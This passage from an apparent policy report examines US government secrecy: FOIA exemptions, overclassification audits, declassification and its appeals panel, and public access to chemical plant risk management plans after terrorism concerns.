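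Exemption 7(F), by contrast, remained rarely used, making up 0.20 percent of citations in 2025, although Alito had written that showing a danger to someone's safety is "not difficult" in most cases about security information. The maps and the department's advice to agencies are therefore good evidence that displacement happened, but its extent cannot be determined from the annual figures. Some of the fall in the use of Exemption 2 was probably not displacement, because agencies also lost the power to use it for file numbers and other trivial material that posed no danger.

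### Secrecy clauses in other laws

Section 130e relies on FOIA's Exemption 3, which lets agencies withhold records under secrecy clauses in other federal laws. A clause qualifies if it leaves the agency no choice about withholding, sets particular criteria for withholding, or names particular types of material to be withheld. A clause enacted after October 28, 2009 must also refer specifically to Exemption 3, so that legislators can see that they are narrowing the right to request records.

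Exemption 3 is attractive to an agency that has lost another argument for withholding a record. Under Exemption 1, a judge has to consider whether officials properly classified the record. Under Exemption 3, the main questions are whether the other law qualifies and whether the record falls within it. If that law leaves no discretion, the agency need not show that releasing the particular record would harm anyone, because Congress has already made that judgment for the whole category.

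Congress had also passed a secrecy statute in 2009, before *Milner*, in response to the 2008 order to release photographs of detainee abuse. The Defense Department had claimed 7(F), arguing that publication would endanger soldiers and civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the appeals court held that so large a group did not count as an "individual." The new statute protected such photographs from disclosure, and the Supreme Court told the lower court to reconsider the case in light of it. The same 2009 act required new secrecy statutes to mention Exemption 3.

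How far Exemption 3 has grown since then depends on what one counts. GAO found that agencies cited 256 statutes under it between fiscal years 2010 and 2019, more than 525,000 times in all. They used it far more often in 2019 than in 2012:

| | Fiscal 2012 | Fiscal 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests processed | 666,000 | 878,000 | +32% |
| Requests denied in part or in full | 231,000 | 385,000 | +67% |
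| Uses of Exemption 3 | 31,000 | 72,000 | +135% |
| Uses per 100 requests processed | 4.7 | 8.2 | about +77% |
| Uses per 100 denials | 13.4 | 18.7 | about +40% |

Use per request rose by about three-quarters. Part of that rise came from agencies withholding information, on any ground, in a larger share of requests, so use per denial grew more slowly.

Most of the increase in the use of Exemption 3 came from a statute on visa records, which has nothing to do with danger. Agencies used that statute 173,879 times over the decade. Total use of the exemption rose by about 31,000 between 2016 and 2017, and the Department of Homeland Security's additional citations of the visa statute account for nearly 28,600 of that. From 2017 to 2019, visas made up more than half of all uses. Without them, agencies used the exemption about 29,000 times a year, compared with roughly 28,000 a year from 2012 to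 2016, assuming visa citations in the earlier period were spread evenly. This comparison is rough because one request can involve several statutes, but it suggests that other uses hardly grew while the number of requests rose by a third.

The 19 statutes that agencies began to cite between 2017 and 2019 account for only 164 of the more than 203,000 uses of the exemption in those years.

More worryingly, courts had found only 81 of the 256 statutes to qualify under Exemption 3. The other 175 are not necessarily invalid. The Department of Justice reviews newly reported statutes and advises agencies on them, and many are so obscure that perhaps nobody has wanted to sue over them. One protects the business records of cranberry handlers and importers, and another protects the locations of significant caves. But several of the untested statutes are danger exceptions, including those for cyber-threat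 information, the electric grid, dangerous germs and toxins, and section 130e itself. An agency can rely on such a statute for years before a judge decides whether it meets Exemption 3's conditions.

### Sensitive Security Information

Security statutes have also widened through amendment. The clearest example is the law on Sensitive Security Information, which is unclassified information that the government thinks would make transport less secure if released. In 1974, after a wave of hijackings, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to withhold what it learned from security research if disclosure would endanger air travelers. After September 11, Congress gave this power to the new Transportation Security Administration and extended it beyond aviation, and it now covers railways, ports and other transport. The test for withholding also changed, from whether disclosure would endanger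 passengers to whether it would be detrimental to "the security of transportation."

In this case, the danger grew along with the exception. Terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in 2004 and the London Underground in 2005. By then, a rule that protected security plans for airports but not railways would have made little sense. Still, the newer wording gives officials more discretion to withhold information, since almost any fact about a security system might help someone defeat it.

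GAO counted 41,206 uses of the statute between 2010 and 2019, making it the third most cited statute under Exemption 3. Nearly all of the uses came from the Department of Homeland Security. The count is a ten-year total, so it does not show whether officials used the statute more often over time. It also covers only FOIA requests, while the label restricts everyday sharing of documents by people inside and outside government.

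In 2009 Congress prohibited the agency from applying the label to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. Presidents have set similar limits on classifying information. In 2014 the staff of the House oversight committee reported to the leaders of both parties that the agency had labeled some information as sensitive to keep it from the public. The staff also found that officials had released other information against the advice of the agency's own experts on the label. These findings suggest that officials sometimes based their decisions on what suited the agency rather than on what was dangerous. A ban on bad motives is hard to enforce when the officials who apply the label also decide whether they have complied with the ban.

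Sensitive Security Information is a marking based in statute, but agencies had also invented more than a hundred markings of their own for unclassified records, such as "For Official Use Only," often without a common definition. In November 2010 President Obama ordered them to replace these with a single system, Controlled Unclassified Information, supervised by the National Archives. An agency may use the new marking only where a law, regulation or government-wide policy already calls for protecting the information. Under the order, the marking alone does not affect whether an agency must release a record, so an official who wants to withhold it under FOIA still needs an exemption that applies.

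## How much classified information did not need to be secret

An agency can usually withhold a record under Exemption 1 if it classifies the record rather than marking it Controlled Unclassified Information, because judges seldom look closely at whether the classification was proper. The more often officials classify records unnecessarily, the more the exemption is likely to hide without good reason. Estimates from well-placed people of the share of classified information that is overclassified include 50, 75, 90 and 99 percent. These were personal judgments, and the people who made them did not all mean the same thing by overclassification.

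### What counts as overclassification

In 2010 Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act without defining "over-classification." The act ordered inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, to evaluate how well their agencies followed the classification rules. They asked the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) what to look for, and it told them that information is overclassified if it fails at least one of the standards in Executive Order 13526. Officials have classified newspaper articles, which fail because the government does not own them, and embassy dinner menus, which fail because they have no bearing on national security.

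The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objected that the worst cases of overclassification pass this test. The order permits officials to classify information but never requires them to, and its categories cover a practically unlimited amount of information. The CIA's waterboarding of prisoners and the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records both fell well within those categories. FAS argued that both were overclassified because secrecy prevented the public from consenting to a major departure from accepted practice. Its definition of overclassification would also cover information whose secrecy interferes with another critical function, such as sharing intelligence with people who need it.

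Under the narrow definition, an auditor can check a document against the order, and a second auditor can repeat the check. The wider definition requires someone to weigh the public's interest in knowing against the harm of disclosure. An official who thinks exposure would ruin a surveillance program will not agree with a critic who thinks voters had a right to decide on it. That is probably why there is no agreed definition and why audits use the narrow one. Because they do, even an audit that found no errors would not answer FAS's complaint.

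### Estimates by officials and commissions

In 1956 a committee of military representatives, led by former assistant defense secretary Charles Coolidge, called the classification system "sound in concept" but concluded that overclassification had reached "serious proportions." According to the Moynihan Commission, which Congress set up in the 1990s to study government secrecy, the committee blamed vague standards and the failure to punish anyone for classifying too much. Its conclusion carries some weight because it came from the military itself, but it was a judgment of the whole system and didn't measure how much information was overclassified.

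The 90 percent figure comes from a task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon. Its members were scientists and engineers, including the nuclear physicist Edward Teller. They thought the volume of classified scientific and technical information "could profitably be decreased" by perhaps as much as 90 percent. They offered this as policy advice, and they described no sample of documents and did not accuse officials of breaking classification rules. They weighed what a rival would gain from American research against what the United States lost by restricting its own scientists, and they expected rivals to learn most technical secrets within one to five years anyway. Part of the reduction would have come from keeping secrets for a shorter time. The members wanted "rigid protection" for high-level military plans, so their figure does not apply to classified information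 in general.

In the early 1970s, William Florence, a retired Air Force classification official, went further than the task force by alleging violations of the executive order. He estimated that the Defense Department had at least 20 million classified documents, and that 99 percent of them did not merit classification under a strict reading of the order. His estimate, which nobody could have checked by reading every document, appears in a 1976 internal CIA history that Unredacted summarized.

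The Moynihan Commission's 1997 report was more favorable to the agencies. Its chapter *Rethinking Classification* credited the 29 departments and agencies that could classify information with serious efforts to improve. It noted growing support for concentrating protection on the secrets whose loss would do the most damage, rather than guarding against every risk. Tom Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, told Congress that the drawbacks of secrecy had greatly impressed the commission, above all the harm to open research. His testimony appears in Unredacted's *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today* (2016).

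Blanton also quoted Thomas Kean, chair of the September 11 commission, who said in 2004 that three quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. That material was current intelligence rather than old files, but it was only what one inquiry had asked to see. The same year, the Pentagon's deputy under secretary for counterintelligence and security told a congressional hearing that 50 percent of the department's information might be overclassified. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006) explains that she was including documents classified at too high a level, such as a Top Secret paper that should have been Secret. The public could not have read those documents even if they had been marked correctly.

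The estimates of 90 percent in 1970 and 50 percent in 2004 concern different material and different tests, so comparing them cannot show whether overclassification grew or shrank. Still, the estimates show that experienced insiders, including an official responsible for protecting secrets, thought there was a great deal of it.

### What reviewers found in the documents

GAO's staff read 111 recently classified documents from five offices in the Office of the Secretary of Defense and questioned the classification of 29, or 26 percent. They did not choose the documents at random, because nobody knows how many classified documents the department holds. The percentage therefore applies only to those 111.

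GAO's doubts about a marking also do not prove that the marking was wrong. Three of the offices replied about 17 of the 29 documents. GAO had doubted whether 13 of those 17 needed all of their Confidential or Secret markings. The offices agreed that the information in five was unclassified and that a sixth document should have been classified at a lower level, and they gave no opinion on three. The other two offices never replied about the remaining 12 documents. The department therefore conceded errors in about 5 percent of the sample, and the real share is probably between 5 and 26 percent.

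The inspectors general who reported under the 2010 act produced more alarming numbers, but these are weaker evidence of unnecessary secrecy. The Defense Department's inspector general found "classification discrepancies" in 70 percent of the documents reviewed and errors in every email. FAS's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* criticizes this review for examining how officials classified information but not what they classified or why. A document that cites the wrong authority counts as discrepant even if all of its contents need protection. GAO found marking errors in 84 percent of the documents it reviewed, more than three times the share it questioned on substance. The Justice Department's inspector general also found many marking errors in 2013, but no "indications of widespread misclassification" as ISOO defined it.

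More recent inspections have the same weakness. In fiscal year 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office examined 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent. The most common was a missing list of sources. Inspectors also checked for over- and underclassification, but the annual report gives no separate rate for either. Four of the five agencies mainly used information that other agencies had classified, and one that reported creating hundreds of classified documents had mostly counted email replies and forwards.

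### The records withdrawn from the National Archives

The most detailed evidence comes from a dispute over old files. In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies to declassify most of their historical records at 25 years old. Some agencies, notably the State Department and the Department of Energy, moved quickly, according to History News Network. Over the next decade the government declassified more than a billion pages, almost four times as much as in the previous 15 years. Other agencies complained that reviewers had released secrets without consulting them. Starting in 1999, the CIA, the Air Force, the Department of Energy, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and National Archives staff rechecked boxes already open to researchers and withdrew at least 25,315 records in ten separate efforts. The CIA and the Air Force worked partly under classified agreements with the Archives.

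The historian Matthew Aid noticed that documents were missing and wrote to the Archives in December 2005. He then supplied 15 examples, and the Archivist asked for an audit. ISOO's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) is based on a sample of 1,353 withdrawn records. The auditors called a withdrawal appropriate if at least some of the record's contents clearly met the standard for classification. They called it inappropriate if none did, or if the agency had reclassified the record without following the rules. They called it questionable if the guidance was vague or the case needed more research.

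| Who withdrew the records | Withdrawn | Sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Clearly inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA (State Department intelligence files) | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| FEMA (Eisenhower Library) | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Archives staff (Kennedy Library) | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA (files a researcher had put online) | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
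| Total | 22,053 | 1,353 | 64% | 12% | 24% |

The 24 percent figure is solid for the sample, but it overstates the share among all withdrawn records. The auditors faulted all 134 FEMA records on procedure, because FEMA had declassified them itself and the rules at the time forbade it to reverse that decision. Some may well have contained real secrets. Without the FEMA records, the figure falls to about 15 percent. The Air Force accounted for 80 percent of the withdrawals in the table but only 30 percent of the sample. Weighting each group by its size, about 12 percent of the withdrawals were clearly inappropriate and 17 percent questionable, or roughly 2,600 and 3,800 records. Center for Effective Government's *National Archives Reclassification Revealed* (2006) put the number that should have stayed public at more than 8,500, which is too high even if every questionable withdrawal was an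 error. The weighted figures are also rough, because the auditors worked in haste, took the boxes they could find and did not sample three groups of withdrawals.

The auditors' test was lenient toward the agencies, because a single classified detail was enough to justify withdrawing a whole record. The CIA had withdrawn some files that had appeared online, and about 45 percent of those withdrawals that passed the test did so only because a CIA official's name was on the record's list of recipients. Nearly all of these records had one of the same two names, and the CIA had already declassified one of the two names elsewhere.

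The Kennedy Library's records show that many documents can meet the standard without needing to be secret. The auditors found that 98 percent of the library's sampled withdrawals were appropriate. But the library had referred its doubtful documents to the agencies whose secrets they might contain. By the time of the audit, those agencies had decided on 668 documents and found 475, or 71 percent, either unclassified or fit to declassify in full. The referred documents differ somewhat from the withdrawals, because the library had left some of them on the shelves.

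The CIA also withdrew records that it knew were unclassified. When it first reviewed the documents it had flagged in the State Department files, it proposed to release 32 percent in full. It then withheld all of them, along with an equal number of unclassified records, to disguise which ones contained secrets. The CIA had some reason to do this, since readers could use a gap in an open box to work out where to look, and it had considered withholding all 55 boxes. But ISOO's director, William Leonard, called such decisions a misuse of the system. Officials answering FOIA requests, and even his own auditors, could not tell which of the withheld records contained secrets.

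The agencies also had a fair complaint. Most of the sampled records did contain classified information, and the Air Force was trying to protect intelligence sources that earlier reviewers, including its own, had missed.

Leonard drew the broad conclusion that even trained classifiers with the latest guides "got it clearly right only 64% of the time." FAS's *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* in effect treats the audit as representative of classification throughout the government. That goes too far, because nearly all of the audited records were more than 25 years old, so they had to meet a stricter standard than new ones, and reviewers had picked them out because they looked suspicious. The error rate for documents written this year could be higher or lower.

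The audit changed how the Archives handles withdrawals. The agencies accepted interim rules requiring that the public be told of each withdrawal and how many records it covers. ISOO then published counts in its *Quarterly Report of Withdrawals of Previously Declassified Records*.

### Automatic declassification

Clinton's 1995 order was meant to make secrets expire without anyone having to argue for their release. Historical records are declassified after 25 years, whether or not anyone has reviewed them, unless they contain exempt information, such as some details of intelligence sources. The order led to the release of a billion pages in its first decade, the largest reduction in secrecy that any of these remedies has produced. The releases don't show that officials were wrong to classify those pages, because a war plan that deserved protection in 1970 can be harmless by 1995.

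In practice, agencies reviewed records before letting their classification expire, and the deadline slipped from the end of 1999 to the end of 2006. The deadline was 2009 for records containing several agencies' secrets and 2011 for recordings. Usually only the agency that created a secret may declassify it, so several agencies can have to review a single document in turn. Defense officials told GAO that they would probably miss the later deadlines. President Obama set a deadline of December 2013 for releasing the backlog of 25-year-old records, and FAS reported that agencies would miss that one too.

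Agencies produce too many new records to review page by page. In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president, cited an estimate that one intelligence agency accumulated a petabyte of classified data every 18 months. The Board calculated that reading that much in a year would take two million employees. In fiscal year 2024 the government had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff working on declassification, 390 of them on automatic declassification. Software may help. The State Department had used it to review 450,000 diplomatic cables by June 2024, and the Board's *CY2025 Report to Congress* lists AI-assisted declassification among its main concerns. The volume keeps growing, and in November 2026 the Defense Department introduced a new system to cope with it, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information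 handling* (2026).

### The appeals panel

Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular classified record for release. If the agency refuses twice, or misses its deadlines, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which President Clinton created in 1995. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff. The CIA can join when its own secrets are at issue. Only the president can overturn the panel's decisions.

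The panel often disagrees with the agencies. It released 24 percent of the first 1,195 documents it decided on, starting in May 1996, in full and 40 percent in part, according to FAS's *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*. Of the 33 documents it decided on in fiscal year 2024, it released 20 in full and six in part, and upheld the agencies on seven. Courts rarely rule against an agency on classified records. Panel members hold clearances and know the subject, so an agency cannot win just by citing its expertise. They also have less reason than the agency to protect its secrets. FAS concluded that the power to declassify should extend beyond the agency that created the secret, and the panel's record is the best evidence for that view.

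These percentages cover only the refusals that requesters chose to appeal, so they don't measure the share of all secrets that are unnecessary. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) describes how a small group of experienced researchers files many of the cases. Delay also raises the release rate, because secrets become less sensitive while appeals are pending. In 2024, the panel decided a 2014 appeal for documents about American involvement in Laos in 1961. It released them in full, but the case for withholding them had been slightly stronger when the agency refused them a decade earlier.

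The panel's main weakness is that it is slow. In fiscal year 2024 it decided 14 appeals and closed another 44 on procedural grounds or because the requester withdrew, while 34 new ones arrived. About 1,200 were pending, and at a net reduction of 24 a year, clearing them would take about 50 years. The executive order told agencies to consider ISCAP's decisions in later cases, but they treated each ruling as applying only to the documents in question. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) argues that not enforcing this instruction may have lengthened the queue.

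ISOO tried to fix both problems on August 17, 2026. Its director wrote in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that more than half of the pending appeals exist because an agency missed a deadline. Under the new procedures, the panel can vote to send those cases back. An agency that never answered the original request gets another year, and one that ignored an internal appeal gets another 180 days. The ISOO (2026) notice sets no penalty for missing the second deadline, so sending a case back could just add a year to the wait. The notice also makes the panel's rulings precedents, which agencies must write into their classification guides.

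### Classification guides and the number of classifiers

A classification guide lists what an agency's staff must classify, at what level and for how long. One bad entry can produce thousands of unnecessary secrets, because employees follow it whenever they classify a new document. Correcting a guide should therefore do more good than correcting documents one at a time. The Air Force revised its guide several times while it was withdrawing records from the Archives, and each version allowed more declassification. In many of the withdrawals that the auditors called inappropriate, the information was already releasable under the latest guide.

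Many agencies neglect their guides, however. In 2006 GAO found Navy and Air Force guides that nobody had reviewed in more than five years, which broke the rules. The Pentagon's central library had an estimated 1,400 guides, but 17 of the organizations GAO examined reported having 2,234. When ISOO examined nine guides from three agencies in fiscal year 2024, eight were deficient. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much to the reader's judgment. At one agency with a sound guide, none of the employees inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed.

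Governments have more often tried to reduce the number of people who can classify. According to the 1976 CIA history, the executive branch cut that number from 1.5 million in 1957 to 55,000 in 1971, but there was "little evidence" that the amount of classified paper fell. Later cuts reduced the number of officials with original classification authority. ISOO's *Report to the President 2004* counts 4,007. By fiscal year 2011 there were 2,362, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012), and by 2024 agencies reported 1,661. Some of the remaining officials had not made a classification decision in more than ten years, so removing their authority would not reduce how much is classified.

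Agencies reported 351,150 original classification decisions and 15.3 million derivative ones in 2004. By 2016 original decisions had fallen by 89 percent, while derivative ones had more than tripled. The increase is partly due to a change in counting, since ISOO has asked agencies since 2009 to include electronic documents in their estimates. Such choices can greatly change the totals. The National Security Agency's total dropped from 12.5 million decisions in 2002 to seven in 2003 because it stopped counting emails.

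Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, has not changed. In June 2022, the National Security Council staff began trying to overhaul the classification rules, but ISOO reported in August 2025 that the discussions had identified some improvements and led to no new policies. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, described overclassification as one of the least addressed failures of modern government. The order was still in force when ISOO revised the panel's procedures that August.

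## Chemical plants' accident plans and the fear of terrorism

FOIA and the classification order govern records that the government holds, but Section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990, applies to private industry. A company that keeps enough of a dangerous chemical must work out how an accident at its plant could kill people off-site and describe this in a plan that Congress wanted the public to see. No older law is a closer parallel to the duties that states now place on AI developers.

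*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) latest proposal to rewrite the program, explains that any facility with more than EPA's threshold quantity for a regulated substance in a process must submit a risk management plan. The plan covers the facility's accident history, its measures to prevent releases, its emergency preparations and a worst-case scenario, which estimates how far a toxic cloud or an explosion would reach. EPA calls the area within that distance the vulnerable zone. The program covers utilities, food factories and farm suppliers as well as refineries and chemical manufacturers.

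Residents can use a worst-case scenario to plan an escape or to press a company to store less of a chemical, but someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible could use it to choose which plant to attack.

### The 1999 law and the reading rooms

EPA originally intended to post the plans online. The FBI objected that a searchable national collection of worst cases would help terrorists choose targets, and EPA agreed to leave the scenarios off its website. But anyone could still have requested them under FOIA and posted them. U.S. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) prevented that. President Clinton signed it on August 5, 1999, about six weeks after the first plans were due.

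The act barred agencies from releasing the scenarios under FOIA, along with any ranking of plants derived from them. An official who deliberately disclosed them faced a fine for each plant, up to $1 million a year in total, but not prison. The restriction was otherwise narrow, covering only the scenario sections of a plan and EPA's database of those sections. The executive summary stayed public. Companies could publish their own scenarios, and states could release data they had collected under their own laws. Officials could pass on the facts in the scenarios as long as they did not release them in the form of a plan or the database. Most companies also had to hold a public meeting within six months to explain their plans, including a summary of the scenarios, and then certify to the FBI director that they had done so.

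Congress also gave the president a year to assess how much internet posting would increase the risk of terrorism and how much disclosure would encourage companies to prevent accidents. He then had to write rules that took account of both. If he missed the deadline, the ban would lapse.

In its assessment of terrorism, the Department of Justice (DOJ, 2000) called the risk that terrorists would try to cause an industrial chemical release "real and credible." It said publishing the scenarios would add to that risk by offering "one-stop shopping," since a terrorist could compare about 15,000 facilities and choose the best targets. The department thought the internet was the most dangerous way to publish them because readers could remain anonymous. This resembles the CIA's mosaic argument, except that here the government restricted the assembled collection and left people some access to the pieces.

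EPA and DOJ's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) describes the rules that followed. The government would open at least 50 reading rooms around the country, where anyone with photo identification could read the scenarios for up to 10 facilities a month (EPA's 2026 proposal gives the limit as 10 a year). Visitors with proof of address could also read the scenarios for every plant that threatened the area where they lived or worked. They could take notes by hand but could not copy or remove anything. People could also check online whether an address might fall within a vulnerable zone, though the system would not name the plant.

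These rules were an early form of tiered access, in which vetted people or bodies get the full information and the public gets a reduced version. Emergency planners could obtain scenarios for official use. Qualified researchers, including those from public interest groups, could also obtain them but could not pass them on.

The limits fit the danger that DOJ had described. At 10 facilities a month, a reader would need 125 years to get through all 15,000, while a resident worried about the local refinery needed one visit. A terrorist would also have to show identification and sign in. The limits still burdened residents considerably. EPA now concedes that even large states have few reading rooms and that these are generally far from the plants. A resident who reached one could not take a copy of the scenario to a town meeting. The ban on rankings is harder to defend, because it kept officials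 from telling the public which plants could do the most harm. That information would help terrorists, but it would also embarrass the companies at the top of the list.

### What EPA withheld after September 2001

Under the 2000 rules, most of the rest of each plan was to go online by the end of that year. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, EPA took its collection of plans off the internet. Anyone who wanted the unrestricted parts then had to visit a reading room, ask a state or local official, or file a FOIA request.

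In 2022 EPA acknowledged that it had restricted access to the whole database, although the law covered only the scenarios. It also acknowledged that it might have violated FOIA, which requires agencies to post records online once people have requested them three times and are likely to do so again. EPA had needed a statute and a formal assessment to keep the scenarios out of FOIA, but it kept the accident histories and emergency plans off the internet simply by no longer publishing them.

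### West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertilizer business in the small town of West, Texas. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them first responders, injured 200 others and leveled much of the town, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram (2014). Neighbors would not have learned of the danger from a risk management plan, because EPA does not include ammonium nitrate among the substances those plans must cover.

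They could have learned about it from another federal disclosure law. Center for Effective Government's *Yet Another Chemical Plant Fire in Texas Underscores the Importance of Disclosure* explains that Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. Companies with large amounts of hazardous chemicals must report them every year to state and local emergency planners. These inventories, known as Tier II reports, are also meant for the public, and the Texas health department used to release them on request.

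It stopped after a ruling by the state's attorney general, Greg Abbott, who was then running for governor. On May 22, 2014, thirteen months after the explosion, Abbott ruled that the public had no right to the inventories because they were "likely to assist in the construction of an explosive weapon" (Texas Observer, *Greg Abbott's Hazmat Hide-and-Seek*, 2014). He relied on a 2003 state homeland security law (King, *Point Austin*, 2014).

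Abbott argued that residents had lost nothing important because they could ask the companies themselves. "You know where they are if you drive around," he told reporters. Associated Press' *Abbott* reported that he also said companies had to answer within 10 days and called the arrangement a "win-win." Several reporters asked companies, and scores of facilities refused to tell them anything, according to Environment America's *Texas Policy Makers Address Ammonium Nitrate Storage*. His campaign spokesman suggested asking fire departments, but the attorney general's office considered them government bodies that could also withhold the reports, according to Texas Tribune's *Abbott* (2014). The state insurance department's website of ammonium nitrate sites showed only one of the dozens of businesses that made or stored fertilizer in North Texas.

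A Texan could therefore see that a fertilizer store existed and write to its owner, but the owner might not reply, and the Texan could not check a reply against the state's records. Clay Jenkins, a Dallas County official, gave Shipp (2014) the example of parents choosing a daycare center, who had no reliable way to find out whether the warehouse next door held explosives. The town of Athens was debating at the time whether to allow another ammonium nitrate store in its center. Officials in Louisiana, Oklahoma and New Mexico told Shipp that their states had always released the same inventories on request.

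Abbott's ruling was poorly suited to the danger it cited. Officials had reason to worry about bomb-making, since the man who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 used ammonium nitrate. But a bomb-maker needs only one supplier, and Abbott was telling people they could find one by driving around. Making people ask one company at a time would hinder someone who wanted to compare targets across the state, which was the danger DOJ had described in 2000, but it would do much less to stop someone from building a bomb.

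The explosion is weak evidence for either side. Texas still released the inventories in 2013, so secrecy did not cause the explosion, but public access did not prevent it either. In 2016 federal investigators concluded that someone had set the fire deliberately, though others dispute this. If the investigators were right, the arsonist probably did not need a state inventory to find fertilizer in a small town.

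### The federal rules since 2017

After the explosion, President Obama ordered agencies to improve safety and security at chemical facilities. EPA has since revised its disclosure rules three times and proposed a fourth revision. The changes concern basic hazard information, such as the names of the chemicals, the plant's accident history and what to do in an emergency, and none would release the worst-case scenarios.

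| Version | Who can get the information | How |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Anyone | Ask the company, which must answer within 45 days |
| 2019 | Nobody has a right to it from the company | The company may choose to share it |
| 2024 | People who live, work or spend significant time within six miles | Ask the company, which must answer within 45 days and keep a record of the request for five years |
| 2026 (proposed) | Anyone | Search an EPA website by county or facility name, without a map |

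EPA canceled the 2017 right of access because it believed the rule had "underweighted security concerns." The agency argued that information that was already public would become more useful to terrorists once gathered in one place. Jones Day's *The Future of EPA's Risk Management Program May Be Found in History* (2025) quotes its warning that the data "could assist terrorists in selecting targets." The 2024 rule addressed that concern by limiting access to neighbors within six miles, a distance EPA chose because 90 percent of worst-case toxic releases would not travel farther. Companies do not have to answer these requests until May 2027.

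EPA gave the public another way to find the information on March 1, 2024, when it launched the Risk Management Public Data Tool, a website with a map and most of the unrestricted parts of the plans. It covered nearly 12,000 facilities, according to EHN's *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*. The American Chemistry Council and other industry groups asked the new administration to remove the tool, citing security. EPA took it down in April 2025 and told The Lever that it was re-evaluating it, according to the outlet's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025).

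The tool displayed the accident records of the same companies that wanted it removed. Their security argument could still be right, but their stake in the outcome is a reason to ask for evidence. EPA could grant the request without producing evidence, because no regulation required it to keep the tool online. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters argued in *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025) that restoring access would save lives.

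In February 2026 EPA proposed to restore the tool and write its contents into the regulations, but to remove the map and end the companies' duty to answer requests from neighbors. It also asked for comments on the alternatives of restoring the tool without a regulation that guarantees its contents or taking it offline permanently. EPA estimates that ending the 2024 disclosure duties would save companies $12.7 million a year, or roughly $1,000 per facility. EDGI (2026), a group that tracks federal environmental data, replied that this cost is negligible compared with the companies' revenues, and that removing the tool had made it harder for the public to comment on the proposal.

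The proposal drew about 31,000 comments. In August 2026 the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule late that year and advised companies to follow the existing rules until then (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The tool was still offline when EPA made its proposal, so residents had the same options as after September 2001.

### Did disclosure prevent accidents or help attackers?

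Disclosure could reduce accidents if companies made their plants safer to avoid alarming the neighbors. In 2000 EPA concluded that public access to the plans would probably make accidents fewer and less severe. EPA's 2026 proposal cites no study that tested this prediction by comparing accident rates at plants with better-informed and less-informed neighbors.

The studies that EPA does cite measure other benefits. Two found that information about local chemical inventories makes property prices more accurate and helps communities direct money to emergency preparation. A 2020 review by Holly Carter, John Drury and Richard Amlôt found that people cope better with a chemical disaster if they have learned about the hazard beforehand, and a 2025 update found that any such education improved people's knowledge and intention to act. These are good reasons to tell people what is stored nearby, even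 if companies do not change their behavior.

Accident totals also cannot settle whether more disclosure would have helped. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports that accidental releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50 percent in recent years, but the scenarios were restricted throughout that time and the data tool was online for less than 14 months.

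There is also little evidence that attackers have used the data. DOJ based its warning in 2000 on trends in terrorism and on terrorists' interest in weapons of mass destruction. Matteo Iaiani and colleagues (2021) compiled a database of deliberate acts against industrial facilities and found 84 in the chemical and petrochemical industries. According to EPA, the database contains no terrorist attack on a North American processing plant after the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. In February 2026, after the data tool had been online for more than a year, EPA wrote that it knew of no new data linking disclosure to crime. It added that its Toxics Release Inventory program publishes information about facilities and their chemicals without any increase in security risks.

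The lack of attacks is weaker evidence that publishing the scenarios is safe than that publishing the rest of the plans is. Terrorists may have ignored chemical plants because they preferred other targets, or because the government had made the best plants to attack hard to identify. We can't tell which, because the scenarios were kept in reading rooms during that period. A single successful attack could also kill more people than many accidents, as EPA and DOJ argued in 2000. It therefore seems reasonable to keep the full set of scenarios off the internet, even though no attacker is known to have wanted it.

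That argument does not extend easily to accident histories and emergency instructions. They contain much less information about how many people an attack would kill, and neighbors need them to prepare. Yet EPA kept this material off the internet for most of the period after 2001, without the kind of assessment Congress had required for the scenarios. The restriction thus came to cover more material while requiring less justification. EPA put the material back online in 2024, but that decision could also be reversed.

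The 2026 proposal is also hard to reconcile with DOJ's original reasoning. The department objected to the internet mainly because people could browse it anonymously. EPA would now end requests from identifiable neighbors, which leave a record, and offer the same information on a website open to anyone in the world. Its remaining protection is to remove the map and restrict searches, which would slow down someone comparing plants across the country. But according to Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*, campaigners already publish a map of the same facilities, updated about once a week, that shows how close each one is to schools and hospitals.

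## Cryptography research and the National Security Agency

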